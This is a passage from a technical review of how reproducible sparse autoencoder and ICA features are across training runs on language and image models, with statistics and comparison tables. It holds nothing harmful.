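| Song and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Average similarity of matched pairs | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Share of features found in at least 95% of other runs | 52% | 81% |

Song and colleagues cite the 30% figure as a result for standard L1 SAEs, but Paulo and Belrose's main experiments used TopK SAEs, so the figure doesn't support Song's side of the dispute.

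Dead features, which almost never fire, probably account for much of the conflict. A dead feature receives little training, so it stays near its random starting direction and has no counterpart in another run. Song and colleagues included such features in their averages, and for the L1 SAE the most common similarity between paired features was close to zero. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that trains inactive features to help reconstruct what the active ones miss. In their L1 dictionary, only 0.3% of the features failed to reappear in nearly every other run, so few can have been dead. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) separates collapsed features from live ones by requiring a cosine similarity above 0.1 between a feature's own encoder and decoder directions. Applying this filter to both architectures would show how much of Song's gap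 remains.

How stable a TopK SAE looks also depends on k, the number of active features, which the researcher chooses. On Pythia, Song and colleagues got their best TopK score at k = 20, the lowest value they tried. Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising k from 32 to 80 cut the share of stable features from 62% to 50%. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256.

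TopK recovers true features well on synthetic data when k is suitable. Song and colleagues found that TopK features had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true features, compared with 0.63 for L1. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested recovery with a stricter threshold of 0.90. At k = 4, TopK recovered all 22 of the true features that the network represented well, while an L1 SAE with similar sparsity recovered 77%. At k = 13, TopK recovered only 11%, although its reconstruction error was far lower than at k = 4.

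For real language models, most of the evidence favours L1, although it reconstructs activations somewhat less accurately. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison at about 60 active features, the L1 SAE explained 83% of the variance in the activations and the TopK SAE 89%. Song and colleagues warn that high consistency with poor reconstruction can mean an SAE has found a repeatable but incomplete set of features. That can't fully explain L1's advantage, because its features were still more stable when the two SAEs reconstructed about equally well. At 86% of the variance explained, 76% of the L1 features were stable, compared with 62% for TopK, although the L1 SAE needed 91 active features to reach that level and the TopK SAE only 32.

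### From pairs of runs to a probability for each feature

Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia and found that about 35% of the features in an average run were missing from all eight others. If every feature had the same 42% chance of being shared with another run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%, would be missing from all eight. The features must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear.

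Gerasimov and colleagues estimate this probability for each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64, using one billion tokens of web text per run. One run serves as the anchor. For each feature i of the anchor, they look for the most similar decoder direction in every other run and count the runs in which the cosine similarity reaches 0.7:

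X_i = number of the 95 other runs with a match for feature i

p̂_i = X_i / 95

X_i is the number of the other 95 runs that contain a match for feature i of the anchor run. If the seeds are independent, X_i follows a binomial distribution with 95 trials and an unknown success probability p_i, the probability that the feature reappears. The estimate p̂_i is X_i/95, so a feature with a match in 76 runs gets 0.80. The binomial model works because every comparison involves the same fixed anchor. Paulo and Belrose compared every run with every other among their nine SAEs, which gives 36 pairs that share runs and so aren't independent. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* treats such pairwise scores as dependent for this reason.

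The estimates form two peaks, with many features returning in nearly every run and a smaller group returning in almost none. The mean is about 0.75, which is also the expected share of the anchor's features that match in a single other run. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but their test also required the encoder directions to match, and their dictionary was twice as large and came from another model.

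Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if p̂ is at least 0.95, which means at least 91 matches in 95 comparisons, and unstable if p̂ is at most 0.05, which means at most four. In their comparison of architectures, 52.2% of the features were stable, 9.8% were unstable, and the other 38% fell in between. A separate comparison of layers gives 44.7% stable and 8.0% unstable for the same model, layer and dictionary size. The paper's layer-by-layer curves use 21 runs per layer instead of 96, which may explain the difference.

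The proportions vary widely between settings. In GPT-2, 22% of the features were unstable at layer 4 but only 3% at layer 10. At layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, the share was 0.5%. At layer 7 of Pythia 160M, it rose from 6% to 47% when the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features, while the same change at layer 4 of GPT-2 reduced it from 22% to 9%. As the training data for the main GPT-2 setting grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

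### How many runs a claim of stability needs

Few research groups will train 96 SAEs, so it matters how much a smaller number of runs can establish. The exact 95% binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval for the match probability p shows this for a single feature. If the feature matches in all n comparisons, the lower limit is the value of p at which that result would have a probability of 2.5%. Solving pⁿ = 0.025 gives p = 0.025^(1/n). If the feature never matches, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

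| Runs compared with the anchor | Lower limit for p if all match | Upper limit for p if none match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 95 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

A study with three to five seeds has only two to four comparisons per anchor feature. Even four matches in four comparisons are compatible with a feature that reappears less than half the time. A feature with a true reappearance probability of 0.6 would have about a 13% chance of matching in all four, and a dictionary can contain thousands of such features. To show with 95% confidence that a feature's reappearance probability is at least 0.95, a researcher would need 72 matches in 72 comparisons.

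Small studies are better suited to estimating dictionary-wide averages, which pool thousands of features. They can also use information from a larger study. In an invented dictionary, loosely modelled on the GPT-2 result, 50% of the features have a reappearance probability of 0.98, 40% have 0.65 and 10% have 0.02. Among features that match in two out of two runs, 74% belong to the most stable group. That share rises to 87% for four out of four and 98% for nine out of nine. A few matches are fairly good evidence of stability here, but only because stable features were already common. At k = 256, where *Neighbor Crowding* found almost no stable features, four matches would justify much less confidence.

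*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses six statistics of a single SAE to predict stability, in order to avoid the extra runs. One statistic is how closely other features crowd around a feature's direction. The prediction reached an AUROC of 0.869, meaning a randomly chosen stable feature received a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one 87% of the time. The score can help researchers decide which features to examine first, but it doesn't estimate the reappearance probability itself, and they would need several seeds to check it in a new setting.

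The interval for the 96 SAEs covers only variation from the initial weights, because Gerasimov and colleagues trained all of them on the same activations in the same order.

### What stable and unstable features do

Unstable features fire less often than stable ones. In Gerasimov and colleagues' test data, unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. Song and colleagues also found that rare features match less well between runs. However, frequency alone only weakly predicts whether an individual feature is stable. Its AUROC in *Neighbor Crowding* was 0.610 (0.5 is guessing).

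To find out whether unstable features matter to the network, Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the SAE's output by setting them to zero. For each number N, they removed either N randomly chosen stable features or 4N randomly chosen unstable ones. They removed more unstable features because those are less active. Stable features fire about 2.4 times as often, so the factor of four more than offsets the difference in frequency. They repeated each draw ten times and measured how much of the activations' variance the SAE still explained. They also inserted the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token.

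In both tests, removing stable features did substantially more harm than removing four times as many unstable ones, which did little. The features were drawn at random, so the result describes a typical unstable feature. A few unstable features could still matter a great deal, and important features do fail to recur in some settings.

Two features with matching directions may also affect the model differently, which the count doesn't measure. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes reporting both how many matched pairs have high decoder similarity and how many pass a test comparing the effects of removing each feature on the model's output. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed rose between layers 6 and 11.

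Gerasimov and colleagues also used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to explain each feature from examples of text on which it fires. The model then used the explanation to predict whether the feature would fire on new passages. The share of features with perfect predictions was 4.5 times as large among stable features as among unstable ones.

Unstable features tend to respond to the spelling of a word. One typical explanation describes words that begin with "Tro". Stable features more often respond to how words are used, such as "so as to" and similar phrases that express purpose. Among explanations that predicted well, "substring" occurred in 39% of those for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" occurred in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 sorted features into the two groups with 88% accuracy. The test had only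 100 features, so the exact 95% interval runs from about 80% to 94%.

These are differences in averages, and a clear explanation is weak evidence that a feature will reappear. Paulo and Belrose also found higher scores for features shared by more runs, but many features found in only one SAE were easy to interpret. One of them fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1, but its counterpart in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10, so a researcher who had trained only that other SAE would have missed the feature.

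### An untrained network and other thresholds

Gerasimov and colleagues tested their measure by repeating the procedure on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. Unstable features dominated across a wide range of matching thresholds, whereas the trained GPT-2 kept a large stable group. Automatic explanations failed the same test, as they had in earlier work by Heap and colleagues, because features of the untrained network could still get high scores. This is one of the best arguments for counting how often features reappear in addition to reading their explanations.

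The control shows that whether SAE training produces stable features depends on the input. It doesn't show that a trained network uses every stable feature found in it, since different SAEs could learn the same pattern in the activations even if that pattern has no effect on later layers.

The counts also depend on the threshold. A feature whose best match has a similarity of 0.72 in every run has a reappearance probability of 1 at a threshold of 0.70 and 0 at a threshold of 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold and found that stricter matching left fewer stable features and more unstable ones. The ranking of the architectures stayed the same, with L1 the most stable, TopK the least, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, in between. Comparisons between SAEs are therefore less sensitive to the threshold than the classification of a single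 feature as stable or unstable. Researchers could report p̂ at several thresholds without further training.

Each of the 95 matches is compared only with the anchor feature, so the matches can differ from each other. For example, two directions can each lie 45 degrees from the anchor, on opposite sides, and be perpendicular to each other. ICASSO's cluster quality index would detect this, but it doesn't measure how many runs contributed, as the reappearance count does.

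### How a subspace can reappear when its features do not

As with CanICA's brain components, a second run can recover the same subspace without recovering the same features in it. Suppose a network's activations can point in any direction in a plane. One SAE covers the plane with three features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, so any point in the plane is a sum of non-negative amounts of two neighbouring features. A second SAE has features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees and can reconstruct the same points equally well. Each feature in the first SAE is 60 degrees from the nearest feature in the second, a cosine similarity of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, all three features count as lost, although both SAEs cover the same plane.

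In a plane, if the second set of features were rotated at random, a given feature would still have a match about 76% of the time, because features up to about 45 degrees apart meet the threshold. Matches are much rarer in higher dimensions. With 20 randomly placed features in a ten-dimensional subspace, the chance that at least one is close enough to match a given feature is only about 15%.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in GPT-2 by measuring how many dimensions the stable and unstable features occupy. They used the effective rank, which starts from the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. These values show how far the directions spread along each of a set of perpendicular axes. Dividing each by their sum gives shares q₁, q₂, …, and the effective rank is

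ER = exp(−Σ q_k log q_k)

The three features in the plane have two equal singular values, so q₁ = q₂ = 0.5 and the effective rank is 2. If q₁ were 0.9 and q₂ were 0.1, the effective rank would be 1.4, because the features would lie mostly along one axis.

Larger sets of features can fill more dimensions, so Gerasimov and colleagues compared sets of equal size. In the 768-dimensional activation space, the unstable features had an effective rank of about 500 (0.65 of the dimensions) and the stable features about 620 (0.81). The unstable features are therefore more concentrated, but they still spread across far more than the two dimensions of a plane.

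They then tested whether the subspace is the same across runs. They took the r most important axes of one SAE's unstable features and measured what fraction of the squared length of another SAE's unstable features lay along them. The result was close to the value within a single SAE. Agreement at high r is less informative than agreement on the first few axes, because a random 500-dimensional subspace would already contain 65% of any vector's squared length on average.

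A second test gives clearer evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify unstable features from their directions in one SAE, and it worked almost as well on other SAEs. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.73 for features with no match in any other run. If a tenth of features were unstable, labelling every feature unstable would score only about 0.2. Unstable features therefore lie in a recognisable region of the activation space that is largely the same across seeds.

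A synthetic model shows that a shared subspace is enough to produce the effect. Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and the other 20 all lying in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly, and these reappeared in nearly every run. Features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the subspaces the SAEs learned for them were clearly more alike than expected by chance.

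In this model, the SAEs fail to separate the 20 true features. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered them from the reconstruction errors. They selected data points with exactly one active unstable feature, subtracted the contribution of all the other features and clustered what was left. The method requires knowing how many features to look for, and substituting the recovered directions into the SAE didn't improve its reconstruction. Still, the partial recovery shows that reappearance counts can be low even when there are real, distinct features that another method might find.

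Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this may not cause every unstable feature in a real model. Some could come from poor optimisation or fitting rare patterns in the training text. Their experiments with dictionaries pooled from many runs also suggest that some less stable directions help reconstruction.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, explain why such shared subspaces might exist. Many concepts vary continuously or in a cycle, and a network may represent them as curves or surfaces, called manifolds, instead of single directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for colours form a curved surface. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved activations from one day towards another, the model's answers also changed smoothly, so the shape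 affects what the model does.

They describe three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the subspace that contains it, and the whole group is active at every point.
- In shattering, each feature covers its own section, and different sections activate different features.
- In dilution, many redundant features cover overlapping sections.

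In each case, different dictionaries can be equally good. Many sets of directions can span the subspace that contains a captured manifold, and a shattered manifold can be divided in different places. For the days of the week, one run might learn a feature for each day, while another learns features that cover pairs of neighbouring days. Both could reconstruct the loop well, but many of their features would not match one-to-one.

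Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE architectures on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. Reconstructing a manifold took many more features than it has dimensions. For calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some features that followed the last digit, firing every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. These experiments varied the architecture, dictionary size and sparsity, so the link to seeds is an inference from the geometry, but it fits the overlap between runs that Gerasimov and colleagues measured directly.

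If this account is right, the unit that reappears is sometimes a group of features, and a confidence measure should score the group. Finding the groups requires more than the decoder directions. Bhalla and colleagues took the top three features for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and tried to sort them by concept. Cosine similarity between decoder directions failed to separate the concepts. Measures of which features tend to fire together or separately distinguished them most clearly.

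## Clustering and pooling components from many runs on language models

In principle, the 96 GPT-2 dictionaries could go through the procedure that ICASSO applies to brain recordings, which pools the estimates from all runs, groups similar ones and scores each group. This would use more information than counting matches around one anchor run, because it also compares the matches with each other. But ICASSO compares every pair of estimates, so the work grows with the square of the pool:

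| Analysis | Runs × components | Estimates | Pairs | Memory at 4 bytes per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICASSO's 2003 test | 15 × 20 | 300 | 44,850 | 0.2 MB |
| ICA on one GPT-2 layer (hypothetical) | 15 × 768 | 11,520 | 66 million | 0.3 GB |
| SAEs on one GPT-2 layer | 96 × 16,384 | 1.57 million | 1.2 trillion | 4.9 TB |

Clustering the components is harder than calculating their similarities. Calculating similarities for 1.2 trillion pairs of 768-dimensional vectors takes about 2 quadrillion operations, which a modern GPU can finish in minutes. Average linkage, as ICASSO uses it, starts from a full table of distances and updates it after every merge. Here the table would fill 4.9 terabytes and the algorithm would need about 1.5 million merges.

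The number of clusters also becomes harder to choose. ICASSO's default is the number of dimensions in the data, but an overcomplete dictionary has more features than dimensions. Setting it to the dictionary size would also give too few clusters, because many features occur in only one run. In Paulo and Belrose's nine Pythia runs, about 35% of an average run's features appeared in no other run. Together, those features number more than three times the dictionary size, and each further run would probably add more.

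A researcher also cannot inspect the clusters by eye, as ICASSO's users do, because 16,384 clusters at half a minute each would take more than 130 hours.

### Cheaper ways to group features

Nearest-neighbour search avoids the full table of pairwise similarities. Matching one anchor run against 95 others takes about 25 billion comparisons, or 2% of all pairs. Even if every run served as the anchor in turn, a researcher would only need to store each feature's best match in each other run, which is 149 million similarities, or 0.6 gigabytes.

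Turning these matches into groups requires another rule. Joining every feature to its matches is single-linkage clustering, which can chain unrelated features together. For example, suppose three directions lie in a plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. Neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.77, above the usual threshold of 0.7, so all three end up in one group, although the outer two have a similarity of only 0.17.

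Gerasimov and colleagues remove duplicates greedily instead. They go through the features of all runs in a fixed order and keep a feature only if its similarity to every feature kept so far is below 0.7. The method needs no table of pairwise similarities. The threshold determines how many features remain, but the result also depends on the order. With the three directions above, starting at 0 degrees keeps two features (0 and 80), while starting at 40 degrees keeps only one. The first feature found represents its group, whereas ICASSO uses the most central member, the centrotype.

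The cluster quality index (Iq) is easier to carry over than the clustering. For SAE features, the similarity is the plain cosine, without ICASSO's absolute value. The average similarity within a group of m unit-length features u₁, …, u_m then depends only on their sum:

(1/m²) Σ u_i · u_j = ‖u₁ + … + u_m‖² / m²

The average similarity to features outside the group can be computed from the sum of the group's features and the sum of all features in the pool. Once the groups are formed, scoring them takes one pass through the features. If an anchor feature has two matches that lie 45 degrees from it on opposite sides, the average similarity within the group is 0.65, compared with 1 for exact copies.

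### Independent component analysis on language models

ICA largely avoids the problem of scale because it returns no more components than the data has dimensions. Fifteen ICA runs on a GPT-2 layer would exceed the 1,000 to 2,000 estimates that ICASSO's documentation recommends, but their 66 million pairwise similarities fit easily in a laptop's memory.

*Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (Li, Matsuda and Yanaka, 2024) applies ICASSO to word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words, to find which directions of meaning are consistent within each language. It compares components only between different runs, which would reduce the 44,850 pairs of the 2003 test to 42,000. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) fits ICA separately to the embeddings of seven languages and finds nearly the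 same directions in all of them. This is a stronger kind of repetition than rerunning with a new seed because the data also differ, much as they do between people in a brain-imaging study.

ICA has been harder to run on language model activations because a few tokens have extremely long vectors and some components keep changing long after the others have settled. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) adapted FastICA to these conditions. They collect one million activations per layer and divide each by its length (row normalisation) so that the longest vectors no longer dominate. They then centre and whiten the data and run FastICA.

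The standard algorithm stops when every component has settled:

max_j LIM_j < 0.0001

LIM_j measures how much the direction of component j changed in the latest iteration, ignoring its sign. Under the strict rule, a single unconverged component can cause the whole fit to be rejected. If a fit fails that rule, Liu and Han accept it when the 95th percentile of the LIM values is within the threshold, and they flag the components that have not converged. With 768 components, this permits about 38 unconverged ones. If a layer fails this rule too, they halve the number of components and try again, down to a minimum of 16.

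The changes increased the number of GPT-2's 12 layers with an accepted fit from 2 to 10:

| Acceptance rule | Raw activations | Row-normalised activations |
|---|---|---|
| All components settled | 2 | 8 |
| All settled, or at least 95% | 6 | 10 |

The total number of iterations also fell by 21.5%. More layers were accepted partly because the fit was better behaved and partly because the rule was more lenient. Row normalisation alone accounts for the increase from 2 to 8.

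### Convergence within one fit and agreement between fits

Liu and Han call components "stable" if they settle over the last iterations of a single fit. A second fit from different initial values could settle just as firmly on different directions. The main text of *ICA Lens* reports no repeated fits, so its components have no reappearance count or cluster quality index.

Liu and Han's results show that convergence implies little about reliability. With only 1,000 row-normalised activations, 9 of the 12 layers passed the strict rule, one more than with a million. A thousand points are far too few to determine 768 directions, because ICA can make a component look non-Gaussian by aligning it with a single activation.

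Gaussian noise has an excess kurtosis of zero, but in a small sample, a direction that points straight at one activation can appear to have a much higher value. After whitening, an activation in 768 dimensions has a typical length of √768, so its projection onto that direction has a fourth power of about 768². This adds 768²/n to the average over n activations. The direction's measured excess kurtosis would be roughly 590 with 1,000 activations, but only about 0.6 with a million.

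The four GPT-2 components that Liu and Han present as test cases have values between 23 and 298, from fits to a million activations. Overfitting of this kind to Gaussian noise can't explain these values, so the components probably reflect real structure in the activations. This doesn't establish whether a second fit would divide that structure into the same components.

People can also interpret most of the components. In a random sample of 150 converged components from three models, annotators labeled 127 with high confidence. A second expert tested these labels on new prompts and found that 121 were supported and the other 6 were partly supported. These checks test what a component responds to, and features that appear in only one SAE can pass similar checks.

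The closest thing to a check across fits is a comparison with public SAEs. For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the SAE feature with the most similar direction. They show the weakest, middle and strongest cases from the annotated sample of each model:

| Model | Weakest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

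At the usual threshold of 0.7, most of the sampled components would have no match. Because ICA and SAEs have different objectives, a match is good evidence that a component doesn't depend on the details of one algorithm, while a missing match is weaker evidence against it.

Repeating the fits would be feasible because each uses a million activations, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues trained each SAE on a billion tokens. Fifteen fits could reuse the same million activations.

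### Eight fits per embedding model

In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) repeated their ICA fits as a check, citing ICASSO as the model. They studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They fitted ICA with 32 components to pairs of sentences, such as an English sentence and its French translation, and measured how much the two sentences differed on each component. In good translation models, one component often accounted for much of the difference. They call this the peak and measure its prominence with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when the sentences differ equally on every component and approaches 1 when one component accounts for all of the difference.

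To test whether the peak depends on the initial values, they took four embedding models and ten language pairs and fitted ICA eight times to each combination. They replaced ICASSO's clustering with greedy matching, since they were mainly interested in the peak component. Its direction was highly consistent in 36 of the 40 combinations:

| Embedding model | Language pairs with a consistent peak |
|---|---|
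| LaBSE | 10 of 10 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 9 of 10 |
| bge-m3 | 7 of 10 |

Eight fits leave considerable uncertainty about any one combination. Even if a peak from one fit matches in all seven others, the exact 95% interval for its probability of reappearing extends down to 0.59. The check also provides little evidence about the other 31 components. Myntti and colleagues chose models and data with a clear peak, so weaker components may be less repeatable.

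Clustering can show competing solutions that a count of reappearances would miss, as one of the failures illustrates. For bge-m3 and Ukrainian, six fits agreed on one peak component, while the other two agreed only with each other. The anchor's component reappears in five of the seven other fits (71%) if the anchor is one of the six, but in only one (14%) if it is one of the two. Clustering would show both groups, so it would be clear that each solution was found more than once.

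The Gini coefficient hardly varied between the eight fits, even for bge-m3 and Ukrainian. Its standard deviation was below 1% of its mean in 39 of the 40 combinations. A summary of the whole decomposition can therefore be very stable even when the underlying component changes.

### Combining sparse autoencoders without removing duplicates

Repeated runs can also serve to build a better dictionary. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, borrowed two ways of combining models from supervised learning. In naive bagging, they train J SAEs from different initial weights and average the reconstructions:

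x̂ = (1/J)(x̂₁ + … + x̂_J)

Each reconstruction is a sum of features, so averaging the reconstructions of J models is equivalent to combining all their features in one dictionary and dividing the activations by J. Ordinary bagging would also train each model on its own bootstrap sample of the data. Gadgil and colleagues omitted this step to isolate the effect of the initial weights, and because they considered it impractical to store resampled data sets of millions or billions of activations.

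In boosting, the SAEs train one after another. The first reconstructs the activations, and each later one reconstructs the error that the earlier ones have left. Gadgil and colleagues trained ensembles of eight SAEs on three language models, using 800 million tokens, and repeated each experiment five times:

| Model | Measure | Single SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | Variance explained | 87.5% | 89.5% | 96.1% |
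| GELU-1L | Stability score | 0.705 | 0.745 | 0.707 |
| Pythia 160M | Variance explained | 90.6% | 92.9% | 99.8% |
| Pythia 160M | Stability score | 0.677 | 0.731 | 0.680 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Variance explained | 92.0% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Stability score | 0.581 | 0.633 | 0.583 |

Both methods reconstruct the activations better than a single SAE, but they use far more features. In the bagged ensembles, the share of features active on a token is the same as in a single SAE, so eight times as many are active.

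The higher stability score of bagging is misleading, because no individual feature has become more reliable. The score takes each feature's highest similarity to any feature in the other four repetitions, then averages over features. This search covers four SAEs when each repetition is a single SAE, and 32 when each is a bagged ensemble. The features come from the same training procedure in both cases, so the larger search explains the whole increase.

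A second score, called diversity, counts the features whose similarity to every other feature in the ensemble is at most 0.7. A feature that occurs in two of the eight SAEs isn't counted, so for bagging the score is the number of features that only one run found. A confidence measure would rank these features last. On Pythia there were about 50,400 of them. If each SAE has 16,384 features, which fits the reported counts, this is 38% of the ensemble, close to Paulo and Belrose's 35% for the same model.

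Duplicates can also cause problems when researchers use the ensemble. In one test, Gadgil and colleagues tried to stop a classifier from using gender to predict a person's profession by removing the 20 features most linked to gender. For professors and nurses, the score was 0.039 with a single SAE, 0.021 with bagging and 0.066 with boosting, where 1 would match a classifier trained on balanced data. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that bagging did worse because the ensemble contained more than 20 similar gender features, so removing 20 left some in place.

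Bagging did better when the task needed only one feature. Its average accuracy at detecting a concept from the single best feature was 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points higher than a single SAE's across all five tests. But the confidence intervals overlapped in every test, and the ensemble had eight times as many features to choose from.

### A dictionary of the features that reappear most often

Gerasimov and colleagues pool the features of several SAEs, remove duplicates with the greedy rule, and use the same SAEs to estimate each remaining feature's reappearance probability. They then build three new SAEs of the original size, 16,384 features each. One starts from the features with the highest probabilities, one from those with the lowest, and one from a random sample of the pool. They train all three briefly on about 2 million more tokens.

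The SAE built from the most repeatable features explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. The SAE built from the least repeatable features did worse than one that started from random weights and trained on the same 2 million tokens. The paper is inconsistent about the SAE built from the random sample, placing it between the other two in one passage and level with the ordinary SAE in another.

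This result from using only unstable features agrees with the earlier finding that removing them does little harm. However, the comparison is somewhat biased against unstable features because they are concentrated in fewer dimensions than stable ones. A dictionary made only of unstable features therefore covers part of the activation space poorly, even if each one is useful alongside others.

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared the dictionary of repeatable features with an ordinary TopK SAE on SAEBench, a set of standard tests:

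| Test | Ordinary SAE | Most repeatable features |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automatic explanations | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Changing one concept without affecting others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

Two scores rose and two fell. The differences are small and have no error bars, so they suggest at most that the new dictionary is about as useful as the old one.

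The main advantage of a pooled dictionary is that it contains fewer unstable features, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. Other ways of making TopK SAEs more stable have reduced reconstruction quality more. For example, Gerasimov and colleagues weighted the training loss toward directions in which the activations vary little, which reduced the share of unstable features but made reconstruction much worse. Pooling avoids that loss but requires several training runs, though a few are enough to produce a dictionary made up mostly of stable features.

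This procedure measures confidence by the reappearance probability, which the researchers estimate before they build the new dictionary. Attaching the same number to the finished features is unsafe, partly because of selection bias. With four source SAEs, a feature has only three other runs in which to reappear, so some moderately stable features will match in all three by luck, and a rule that picks the highest estimates favours them. Re-estimating the probabilities on runs not used in the selection would remove this bias.

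The second is the further training, which changes the features. In one example, all the selected features had probabilities of at least about 0.3 before this training, and some had lower probabilities afterwards. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less repeatable directions help with reconstruction. Because the features change, a researcher who wants a confidence value for a feature in the finished dictionary has to match it against independent runs after the training.

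## When agreement between runs misleads: archetypal autoencoders and massive activations

Matching a feature against other runs is informative only if those runs could have come out differently. Runs that start from the same dictionary may agree just because training hasn't moved them far apart. Conversely, a component that the network depends on may seem not to recur because each run represents it with different features. Research on SAEs includes an example of each problem.

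### Features built from data points

A feature in an ordinary SAE can point in any direction in activation space. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the instability to this freedom and restricts it by requiring each feature to be a weighted average of real activations. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the data. For three data points, it is the triangle with those points as its corners. The constraint comes from archetypal analysis (Cutler and Breiman, 1994).

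Using every activation would be infeasible, since a data set can contain more than 100 million. Fel and colleagues therefore grouped the activations with k-means clustering and kept only the cluster averages, or centroids, of which they used 32,000. Each feature d_i is then

d_i = w_i1 c_1 + w_i2 c_2 + … + λ_i

where the c's are the centroids and the weights w are non-negative and sum to 1. The offset λ_i has a limited length and lets a feature move slightly outside the hull, because the centroids don't reach the outermost data points. Training adjusts the weights and offsets but leaves the centroids fixed. An SAE with offsets is called a relaxed archetypal SAE.

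The stability score is the average cosine similarity under the best one-to-one matching, over four runs. On the image model DINOv2, with 2,000 features, a TopK SAE scored 0.542 and the relaxed archetypal SAE 0.927. The two explained almost the same share of the variance, 89.5% and 89.3%. An older method, semi-non-negative matrix factorisation, was about as stable (0.925) but explained only 67%. The archetypal constraint therefore seemed to remove most of the instability with almost no loss of explained variance.

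The researchers' summary of the work, *Archetypal SAEs* (2025), takes a score of 0.4 or 0.5 to mean that retraining replaces almost half of the concepts. But like Song and colleagues' averages, the score doesn't measure the share of features that match, because it could be 0.5 even if no pair reached 0.7.

### A shared starting point

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute the high score to how the dictionary is initialized. In the published implementation, the first feature starts with all its weight on the first centroid, the second feature on the second centroid, and so on. All runs use the same centroids, so they begin with identical dictionaries and a stability score of 1. The encoder weights differ between runs, but they can affect the dictionary only through training.

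Brzozowski and Chung compared the sources of randomness that each study varied. Paulo and Belrose, like Song and colleagues, gave each run new initial weights and kept the order of the training batches fixed. Fel and colleagues changed the batch order and kept the archetypal dictionary's starting point fixed. Their ordinary TopK SAEs did not share a starting point, so the comparison between 0.542 and 0.927 varies both the type of dictionary and whether the runs start from the same point.

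Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability from stabilisation. Two runs are stable if their dictionaries agree at the end of training. They stabilise if their dictionaries start out different and move towards a common one. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data determine the result. Plotting the distance between runs throughout training shows whether it occurs.

They did this for SAEs with 4,096 features on layer 6 of Pythia 160M. Distance here is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour in the other run, averaged over features. With the shared start, the distance between archetypal runs stayed at about zero. With random weights and offsets, it fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 after 50 million tokens. Unconstrained TopK SAEs with random starts reached 0.17, about half that distance.

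The random start may have put the archetypal SAE at a disadvantage. If the random weights spread over many centroids, every feature begins close to the average of the data, plus a random offset. It might be fairer to run k-means separately for each SAE, on a different sample of activations. The archetypal constraint might do better with centroids that are independent and well placed, but Brzozowski and Chung didn't test this.

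A second experiment removed the constraint and kept the shared start. It used the example that Fel and colleagues had published, with DINOv2 activations for pictures of rabbits, and repeated the test on Pythia. Distances here use one-to-one matching:

| SAE | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: variance explained | Pythia: distance | Pythia: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
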